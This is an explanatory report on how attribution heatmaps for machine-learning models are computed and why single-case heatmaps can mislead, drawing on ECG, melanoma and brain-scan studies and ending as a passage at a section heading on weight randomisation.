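# Why single-case explanation heatmaps can mislead, and how to evaluate attributions across a dataset against domain knowledge

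## What an attribution heatmap is and how it is computed

An attribution method explains a trained machine-learning model's output for a single input. It assigns a number to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, each word of a sentence or each voltage reading in a heart recording. This number, called the part's attribution or relevance, represents how much that part mattered to the output. Colouring the input by these numbers produces a heatmap. Doctors and engineers use heatmaps to judge whether a model relied on something sensible, such as the tumour in a scan, or something irrelevant, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner.

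But "how much a part mattered" has more than one reasonable meaning, and the common methods compute different ones. The mathematical survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with the heatmap. Most of these assumptions can be written in a line or two of algebra.

### What a classifier outputs

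A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as pixel brightnesses or voltages, and computes a score for each class. For example, in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to score heart recordings for 23 diagnostic statements. They passed each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that one recording can score high for several conditions at once.

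An attribution belongs to one input and one of these scores. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a list $R = (R_1, \dots, R_d)$ with one entry for each entry of the input. A heatmap usually shows $R_i$ in red where it is positive, meaning that part of the input pushed the score up, and in blue where it is negative. A network with 23 outputs therefore has 23 heatmaps for every recording, and "the" heatmap of a case usually means the one for the diagnosis in question. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the score of the chosen class.

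### Sensitivity and contribution

Take a model small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1 + 2x_2$$

and give it the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 10$. The output is 25. Which of the two inputs mattered more?

One way to measure how sensitive the output is to each input is to change that input slightly and observe the output. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.5, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.2, so the output is more sensitive to $x_1$.

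Another way is to calculate how much each input contributed to the output of 25. To do this, we compare the case with a reference input, which represents the inputs being "absent". Somebody has to decide what absent means. If the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0, then $x_1$ contributed 5 × 1 = 5 and $x_2$ contributed 2 × 10 = 20. By this measure, $x_2$ is four times as important as $x_1$.

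| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the input | 1 | 10 | |
| Sensitivity | 5 | 2 | |
| Contribution, reference (0, 0) | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Contribution, reference (0, 9) | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The last row uses a different reference, where the output is 18. The contributions now add up to 25 − 18 = 7, and $x_1$ ranks highest again, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

Neither answer is wrong. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, a 2019 paper on measuring explanation quality, recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately because they capture different things. It adds that multiplying a sensitivity by the input gives an estimate of a contribution. Readers need to know which kind a heatmap shows, and they can't tell from the picture alone.

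In the linear model, a part of the input whose value equals its reference value gets a contribution of exactly zero, however heavily the model weights it. For example, black pixels get a contribution of zero when the reference is a black image, as do flat stretches of a signal when the reference is a flat line at the same level.

### Methods that measure sensitivity

The simplest method is the gradient, also known as saliency:

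$$R_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the slope of the score with respect to part $i$, which is how fast the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. In the linear model, it is the weight, 5 or 2. For a deep network, standard software computes all the slopes in one pass backwards from the output to the input. Many saliency maps show the absolute value of the slope, which hides whether increasing $x_i$ would raise or lower the score.

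Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look speckled, because the slope can jump between inputs that hardly differ. SmoothGrad averages the speckle away:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad takes $n$ copies of the input, adds a little random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to each, and averages the gradients. Some versions average absolute values, and a related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that, in the limit of many copies, the signed average is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the model, so SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but that of the smoothed model.

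*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) demonstrates this limitation on a regression problem, using a model with known effects. Three of the inputs had linear effects, and both methods consistently gave each of them a relevance close to one. That is the correct slope, but it doesn't measure how much a particular value of the input added to a particular prediction, and the paper concludes that both methods are unsuitable for that purpose.

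Slopes have a second weakness, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example. It uses the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ no relevance, even though $x$ is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

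### Methods that measure contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the part:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is the part's contribution relative to a reference of zero, assuming the slope is constant from zero to $x_i$. This is true of the linear model above, where the method returns 5 and 20. The flattening function's slope changes along the way, so at $x = 2$ the product is 2 × 0 = 0, which is no better than the gradient alone.

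Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs this by looking at the slope along the whole way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the reference input. The formula averages the slope along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies it by the change in part $i$. In the flattening example, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the input changes by 2, so $x$ receives ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

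The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the variables. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), each variable gets ½. From the reference (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, because only $x_2$ differs between the reference and the input.

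Sundararajan and colleagues justify the need for a reference by comparing attribution to blame. When people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the reference for photographs and a vector of zeros for text, and advise checking that the model's score at the reference is close to zero. For a heart signal, the obvious reference is a flat line.

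SHAP-type methods go back to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. The parts of the input play the role of the players:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of parts that leaves out part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Part $i$'s attribution is the average change in output when it is switched on, taken over every order in which the parts can be switched on one at a time. "Switched off" again needs a definition, and the simplest is to give the part its reference value and subtract the output at the reference, so that the empty set has value zero.

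Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but they can still differ from Integrated Gradients. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole credit of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley values average over the two orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be switched from their reference values to their actual values. In either order, the first switch leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each variable gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example and were themselves proposing Integrated Gradients, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

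With $d$ parts there are $2^d$ possible sets, so an exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Practical versions approximate it. KernelSHAP tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted regression to the outputs. DeepSHAP passes differences from a reference backwards through the network. GradSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs drawn from the data.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works back. The output unit begins with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they sent. Under the most common rule, LRP-ε,

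$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the signal that unit $i$ sent to unit $j$ (its activation times the weight of the connection), $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ received, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. If a unit received 6 from one neighbour and 2 from another, the first gets three quarters of its relevance and the second gets one quarter. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the input, and the total stays roughly the same throughout.

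Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε gives the same values as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, as long as ε is negligible. They also wrote several of these methods in one common form, in which some kind of slope is multiplied by the input or by its difference from the reference. The multiplication makes heatmaps look sharper, but they considered it unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the model's reasoning and how much from the original image.

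The SIGN variant of such a method multiplies by the sign of the input (+1 or −1) instead of its value, so a large reading does not receive a large relevance because of its size alone. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) tested this variant on heart signals.

Grad-CAM stands somewhat apart, because it reads the network near its end instead of at the input. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters along an image or a signal. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A_k$ that records how strongly the filter responded at each position $p$. Then

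$$R_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,p}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{k,p}}$$

with $Z$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average slope of the score with respect to it, adds the maps up, and keeps only what is positive. By the last convolutional layer few positions usually remain, so software has to stretch the map to the size of the input, and the result is coarse. It combines a slope with an activation, which brings it closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity, but in its usual form the values do not add up to any change in the output.

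### Local and global explanations

Each formula so far produces a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A global explanation describes how a model or an explanation method behaves over many cases, and can be built by combining many local explanations. Wagner and colleagues call this combined kind "glocal".

"Local" and "global" also have another sense in the literature. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, even though both concern a single input. In this report, "local" means one case and "global" means many.

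### Plausibility and faithfulness

A heatmap can be judged on its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, and on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for this distinction, though it credits earlier work for the terms.

Either can occur without the other. Suppose a developer trains a second program on justifications written by people, then has it justify each of the model's decisions. Its justifications will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model made the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about this combination. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

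They also describe an imaginary system that produces useful but entirely unfaithful heatmaps for text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every heatmap would misrepresent which words the model relied on. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that heatmaps are faithful.

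Expert approval does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They apply the same reasoning to correct answers supplied by humans, since these express what the model *should* do. A clinical guideline does the same, so a heatmap that agrees with one is plausible but not necessarily faithful.

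Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare the heatmap with it, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that these tests make different assumptions, that their conclusions vary with the task and the model, and that the problem remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful at all.

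Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption among people who treat heatmaps as faithful that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The product $x_1 x_2$ violates this assumption. Starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone to 1 leaves the product at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. Giving each input ½ is a reasonable way to split the credit but a poor description of what the function does. A heatmap has only one number per part, so it cannot show that the inputs have an effect only together.

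### One heartbeat on an ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that the heart's electrical activity produces at the skin. A standard recording has 12 leads, which are traces of the same heartbeats from different angles. Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and the other six, the precordial leads V1 to V6, come from electrodes across the chest.

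Each beat draws the same sequence of shapes, from left to right:

| Part of the beat | What it is | Height |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | The upper chambers (atria) activate | Low bump |
| PR interval | From the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | Nearly flat, apart from the P wave |
| QRS complex | The lower chambers (ventricles) activate; its upward spike is the R-peak | Tallest part, usually by far |
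| ST segment | From the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave | Nearly flat in a healthy heart |
| T wave | The ventricles recover electrically | Broad and fairly tall |

European texts often call the PR interval the PQ interval. Heights and shapes differ between leads, and in some leads the main spike points down. The height of a part of the trace doesn't indicate its medical importance. For example, a doctor who suspects poor blood supply to the heart muscle looks mainly at the ST segment, which is almost flat and sits between two tall waves.

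Much of the research on explaining ECG models uses one public dataset, PTB-XL. It holds 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead recordings from 18,869 patients. Up to 71 different statements describe the diagnosis, rhythm and signal shape, each with a confidence score between 0 and 100%. Gumpfer and colleagues used PTB-XL to train four networks, each of which predicts whether a recording shows one particular heart condition.

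A ten-second, 12-lead PTB-XL recording at 500 readings per second contains 10 × 500 × 12 = 60,000 voltages, and a heatmap assigns a relevance to each one. Researchers usually feed their networks shorter excerpts. Wagner and colleagues used 2.5 seconds at 100 readings per second, or 3,000 voltages. Exact Shapley values are practical for only about 20 inputs, so SHAP-type methods that treat every ECG reading as a separate input have to use approximations such as DeepSHAP and GradSHAP.

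## Why a convincing heatmap for one case can mislead

Suppose a network flags an ECG for poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and the heatmap is red on the ST segment, where a cardiologist would also look. This one heatmap doesn't establish that the network has learned to read the ST segment. The network may do something else on the next recording, and this recording may have been chosen because its heatmap looked good. Another attribution method may give a different map. Even an accurate map doesn't show what the network measured in the red part. These problems have different causes, so fixing one doesn't fix the others.

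### From one case to a general pattern

Suppose relevance falls on the ST segment in some unknown share of the recordings that the network flags. A randomly drawn flagged recording shows this pattern with a probability equal to that share. If the share were only 10%, the first recording drawn would show the pattern one time in ten. Seeing the pattern once therefore excludes only shares below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

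In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, the philosophers Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue that a saliency map, by which they mean the gradient, describes only how a linear approximation of the network behaves close to one input. Two inputs that look alike to a person can have quite different maps. Understanding the network in general would mean knowing how it behaves on many inputs, and there are about $10^{236}$ possible inputs even for images of 28 × 28 pixels, each either black or white. Räz and Beisbart are answering the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued that heatmaps and similar tests give scientists enough high-level knowledge of a network to study the world with it.

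Räz and Beisbart doubt that researchers could generalise from a sample of heatmaps. If the network is strongly nonlinear, the sample might have to be impractically large. The individual maps would also have to be reliable, which they regard as contested, partly because of tests that check whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised.

How much the first reason matters depends on what the sample is for. No sample can explain a network's behaviour at every possible input, but a random sample can estimate how often relevance falls on the ST segment among one hospital's patients. As in a poll, the sample needed doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs. A hundred randomly drawn recordings are enough to estimate a percentage to within about ten points. The second reason is harder to answer, because collecting more maps doesn't help if they all have the same fault.

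### Selected examples and sympathetic viewers

The heatmap in a talk or a brochure is seldom chosen at random, because people naturally illustrate a point with a clear example, even when they don't intend to mislead. If a pattern occurs in one recording out of ten, someone who looks through 50 recordings has a 99.5% chance ($1 - 0.9^{50}$) of finding at least one example.

Selection can also happen before anyone sees a heatmap. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) compared heatmaps with three signs that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. The study used 100 magnified photographs of skin lesions that the network had correctly classified as melanoma, so it can't show whether the maps look worse when the network is wrong. A doctor would need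 to know that before using them to catch mistakes.

People tend to disregard information that conflicts with what they already believe, which biases how they read a heatmap. To limit this, Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues had two dermatologists grade each photograph before they saw the maps, and hid the names of the methods. The results still depended on what counted as a match. The dermatologists graded both the lesion and the map from 0 to 2, and the study counted grades one step apart as "partial agreement". On asymmetry and borders together, Grad-CAM's map agreed at least partially with the lesion in 92% of gradings, but agreed fully in only 43%. If both grades were random and equally likely, they would come within one step of each other 78% of the time and match exactly 33% of the time. These baselines are rough because the real grades were not evenly spread, but they make 92% look much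 less impressive.

Experts also disagree about whether a given map is convincing. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely heatmaps of 25 brain scans matched their own judgement. The ratings for each map varied widely, with a standard deviation of between 2.4 and 3.0 points. A higher rating also did not guarantee a correct prediction. Of the four maps printed in the paper, one for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while two for wrong predictions averaged 4.1 and 6.7, although Jin and colleagues note a possible problem with the official label of the scan rated 6.7.

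### Different methods, different maps

The melanoma study applied five methods to the same network and the same 100 photographs. Besides Grad-CAM, it used Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which combine the network's feature maps in other ways, and LIME, which greys out patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. The table shows how often each method's maps fully agreed with the dermatologists' reading of the lesion.

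| Method | Asymmetry | Border | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.5% | 32.6% | 34.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.5% | 38.9% | 20.5% |
| Score-CAM | 38.0% | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 26.0% | 32.6% | 37.5% |
| LIME | 57.5% | 34.7% | 14.5% |

LIME ranked first on asymmetry and last on colour, and Eigen-CAM did the opposite. Someone could therefore use the Eigen-CAM maps to argue that the network attends to colour, or the LIME maps to argue that it attends to asymmetry.

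Researchers call this the disagreement problem, a name from 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is harmless, since a sensitivity map and a contribution map can differ and both be right. But readers can't distinguish harmless disagreement from error unless they know which kind each map is.

Having many methods to choose from also makes a lucky match more likely. Suppose each of five maps has a 30% chance of looking right for reasons unrelated to the network's reasoning. If the methods were independent, at least one map would look right 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). Methods as closely related as Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 30%. Five methods is also a small selection, since the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues,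 2026) counted 33 explanation methods in 51 studies.

The remedy is to choose a method before looking at the maps, based on something other than how they look. Jin and colleagues did this by comparing 16 methods on how accurately each reflected the network's decisions, then showing the surgeons only the one that scored best, SmoothGrad.

### Maps that follow the picture

A heatmap can look medically sensible because it follows the outlines of the input. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that some methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned, and that these maps often work like edge detectors. This is misleading in dermatology because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, so a map that merely traces a lesion's edge can seem to show that the network has recognized that sign.

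Their own results don't show this failure, since they report that most of the five methods missed the borders. But they found other matches that they attribute to the form of the map. LIME divides the image into irregular patches, which makes a symmetrical map almost impossible. Melanomas are usually asymmetrical too, so LIME scored well on asymmetry whether or not the network had detected any. Eigen-CAM often highlighted a rectangle covering the whole lesion, including the abnormal colours. Its formula doesn't include any class score, so it would produce the same map to explain why the network had *not* chosen melanoma. Both dermatologists ranked these two methods lowest, so experienced viewers can sometimes tell when a good score is misleading.

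A match was even more likely because a separate network had outlined each lesion and removed most of the background before classification. Little else was left to highlight, so a heatmap that landed on the lesion was hardly evidence that the classifier used medically relevant features.

On an ECG, an attribution method that multiplies the model's gradient at each point by the voltage gives more weight to the tall QRS complex. The resulting heatmap often looks sensible because doctors use that part of the beat for many diagnoses.

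### The right place, but which property?

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap only shows where the relevant readings are. A T wave can be too tall, have the wrong shape or come at the wrong time, and the heatmap could mark it red in any of these cases.

A small example shows how completely a map can hide the difference. Let the T wave consist of five readings, (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), and take two simple models:

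- Model A outputs the largest reading, wherever it occurs.
- Model B outputs the third reading, whatever the others are.

Both models output 2, and in both the slope is 1 for the third reading and 0 for the rest. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a flat reference therefore each give the two models identical maps, with all the relevance on the peak. If the wave is delayed by one step, to (0, 0, 1, 2, 1), model A still outputs 2, but model B outputs 1. Model B depends on the wave's timing and model A only on its height, which the first recording's maps can't show. The second recording's maps do show it, because model A's relevance moves with the peak while model B's stays on the third reading.

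Jin and colleagues chose the most faithful of 16 methods, but its maps didn't noticeably help the surgeons spot wrong predictions. They attribute this to the lack of reasons, context or description of clinical features in the maps. A surgeon can't tell from a bright patch over a tumour whether the network responded to its size, edge or brightness.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

People often use a heatmap to predict how changing the input would change the score. They expect the score to rise when a part with high positive relevance increases, and to stay the same when a part with no relevance changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is reliable in general for methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

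They cite clinical trial researchers who calculated Shapley values for patient eligibility rules and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit. According to the theorem, a value near zero does not guarantee that a rule has no effect.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, then each part gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

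A further assumption is that the reference lies at least partly outside the small range of values the user is asking about, as a black image or a flat line normally does. Another is that the family of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces that bend where needed, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent.

The proof works by bending the model somewhere between the input and the reference. Take a single input $x = 1$ with the reference 0, and ask whether the output rises or falls as $x$ moves from 0.9 to 1.1. With only one input, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three models, all with $f(1) = 1$:

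| Model | From 0 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 0 to 0.9 | Rises | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | Rises from 0 to 1.1 | Falls | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 3 | Falls from 5 to 0.9 | Rises | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near $x = 1$. Models 1 and 3 have attributions with opposite signs, even though they are identical near $x = 1$. The same construction works with many inputs if the model depends on only one of them, because linearity then forces that input's attribution to be the same as if it were the only input.

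To state the result, imagine a user who looks only at the attribution and guesses whether the output rises or falls. Let $s_{\text{rise}}$ be the user's chance of guessing correctly for the rising model that is hardest to recognise, and $s_{\text{fall}}$ the same for falling models. However clever the rule for guessing,

$$s_{\text{rise}} + s_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1. In this worst-case sense, the attribution is no better than a coin toss. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as "the output depends on this part" and "it doesn't".

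The worst case may be rare, and the theorem covers every model in the family, including strange ones that no training run would produce. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a much simpler family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They showed that for suitable references the sign of the attribution contradicts the true slope at $x = 1$ in more than a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on eight ordinary datasets, five tabular and three of images, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

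The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, which limits their relevance to medical use because doctors ask about whole regions, such as a tumour or an ST segment. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't measure how badly the methods do on regions in practice.

The theorem also has limits. If the model is linear, common methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for small enough changes the gradient gives the right answer. Users can also skip attributions, change the part of the input they care about, and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for models whose output can't change too abruptly, given enough repetitions, which is a guarantee that a heatmap can't give. However, it can take a lot of runs to answer one question. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to the ten pixels of a watermark,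 and about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time without ever raising a false alarm.

### What heatmaps do to doctors' decisions

A heatmap with all these weaknesses might still help a doctor, who has knowledge the network lacks. Jin and colleagues tested this with 35 neurosurgeons and trainees. They judged whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They assessed each scan first on their own, then after seeing the network's prediction, and finally after seeing the heatmap as well. The network was right on 88.0% of the scans.

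| | Average accuracy | Answers changed at this stage | Changes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% | | |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | 44 | 8 (18%) |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | 13 | 4 (31%) |

The prediction helped significantly (p = 0.002), but adding the heatmap made no significant further difference (p = 0.35). The 31% figure represents only four answers out of 759, too few to show that heatmaps mislead more than predictions do. Surgeons gave a net five more correct answers after seeing the heatmap, but it may not have caused the improvement, because it always came last and some surgeons may simply have reconsidered. If the heatmap had shown surgeons when to overrule the network, they should have been more accurate with it than either they or the network were alone, but they did not significantly outperform the network.

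Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models, 37 of which used attribution methods. Explanations, whether attributions or other types, increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. The count for decisions is too generous because it includes the neurosurgeon study as a success. Accuracy in that study rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of the rise came before the surgeons had seen a heatmap.

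The review concludes from the more rigorous studies that attribution maps improve doctors' opinion of a model but rarely make the doctors more accurate. In one study it describes, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency department physicians a network's reading of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested 92 radiologists with hand-drawn heatmaps, which did not make them any less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

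Liu and colleagues, however, whose system used Grad-CAM, reported significantly better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three medical centres. The evidence as a whole is also weak, as Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Their review left out time series, so none of its numbers come from ECGs. Still, the gap between trust and accuracy is worrying, because a map that makes doctors more confident but no more accurate could make a wrong prediction harder to catch.

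### What one heatmap is good for

A single heatmap can still be useful. Räz and Beisbart report that Sullivan defends heatmaps partly as a diagnostic tool, because they can reveal when a model gives too much weight to something irrelevant. One case is enough to refute the claim that a network never uses the hospital's stamp in the corner, whereas showing that it generally uses the ST segment takes many cases.

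Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues similarly argue that a map centred on a lesion does not prove that the network has learned anything medically meaningful, though a map centred on a clearly irrelevant area could give a doctor reason to ignore the prediction. A map that shows no such problem is weaker evidence, because heatmaps can fail to reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for.

Even an alarming heatmap needs checking, because the attribution method may have assigned relevance to the wrong part of the image. The simplest check is to change the suspicious part and run the network again. For example, if a heatmap highlights a stamp on an X-ray, a developer can cover the stamp and see whether the score changes. If it does, the developer can repeat the test on a few hundred other X-rays to find out how common the problem is.

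## Checking that an explanation method follows the model

Cardiologists look for ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, mainly in the ST segment. If a network's heatmaps for ischaemia mostly highlight other parts of the beat, the network may have learned something else, or the attribution method may have failed to show what it learned. Agreement with a guideline depends on both, which gives four cases:

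| | The method shows what the network uses | The method doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the ST segment | Relevance falls on the ST segment, and a sound network looks sound | Relevance falls elsewhere, and a sound network looks faulty |
| The network uses something else | Relevance falls elsewhere, and a faulty network looks faulty | Relevance can fall anywhere, so a faulty network can look sound |

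Heatmaps that miss the ST segment could come from a faulty network, a faulty explanation method or both, and a developer who guesses wrong might retrain a sound network. Heatmaps that highlight the ST segment are ambiguous too, because a method that always highlighted the middle of the beat would produce them whatever the network had learned.

Gumpfer and colleagues removed one of the two unknowns by applying 13 methods to the same networks and recordings. On their ischaemia network, one version of LRP put 63.8% of its positive relevance in the ST segment and another put 4.6% there. Because both figures describe the same network, at most one can accurately measure how much it relies on the ST segment. We can't tell from the comparison which, if either, is accurate. If the network ignored the ST segment, 4.6% would be closer to the truth.

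Gumpfer and colleagues did not test which features their networks use, but they give two reasons to think the networks use those described in the guidelines. First, the networks had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a random recording with the condition above a random recording without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Second, an earlier study of the same architecture had also found that relevance was concentrated in the leads named in the guidelines. Neither reason is conclusive, because a network can reach a high AUROC by using a shortcut, and the earlier study itself relied on heatmaps.

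To decide which method to trust, researchers need tests that don't involve the guideline. They can randomise the network's weights, retrain the network from a new random start, perturb the readings that a heatmap ranks highest, or train a network on a task whose answer they know.

### Twelve methods on the same networks

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran the first three of these tests on 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Software had condensed each ten-second recording into a median beat, one representative heartbeat with most of the noise averaged out.

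Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine labels, 90 in all. The labels were normal (sinus) rhythm, its slow and fast forms, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main chamber). The ten networks for each label differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every label. The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods, which produced more than 1.5 million heatmaps.

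Most of the methods are gradients, Grad-CAM, SHAP-type methods or relatives of Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a reference-based method.

Arends and colleagues first used the Pearson correlation to measure how similar the methods' maps were for the same network and ECG. The correlation is 1 when two maps rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad resembled each other. Gradient times input resembled neither, but it correlated moderately with the methods that use a reference input. Within that group, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepSHAP to 0.96 between GradSHAP and a smoothed Integrated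 Gradients. Correlations between families were uniformly low.

This is roughly the divide between sensitivity and contribution, so we would expect much of the disagreement. Arends and colleagues therefore use these correlations to describe the methods, not to judge which are right. The disagreement within the Grad-CAM family, where correlations were mostly below 0.10, is harder to explain.

### Randomising the weights

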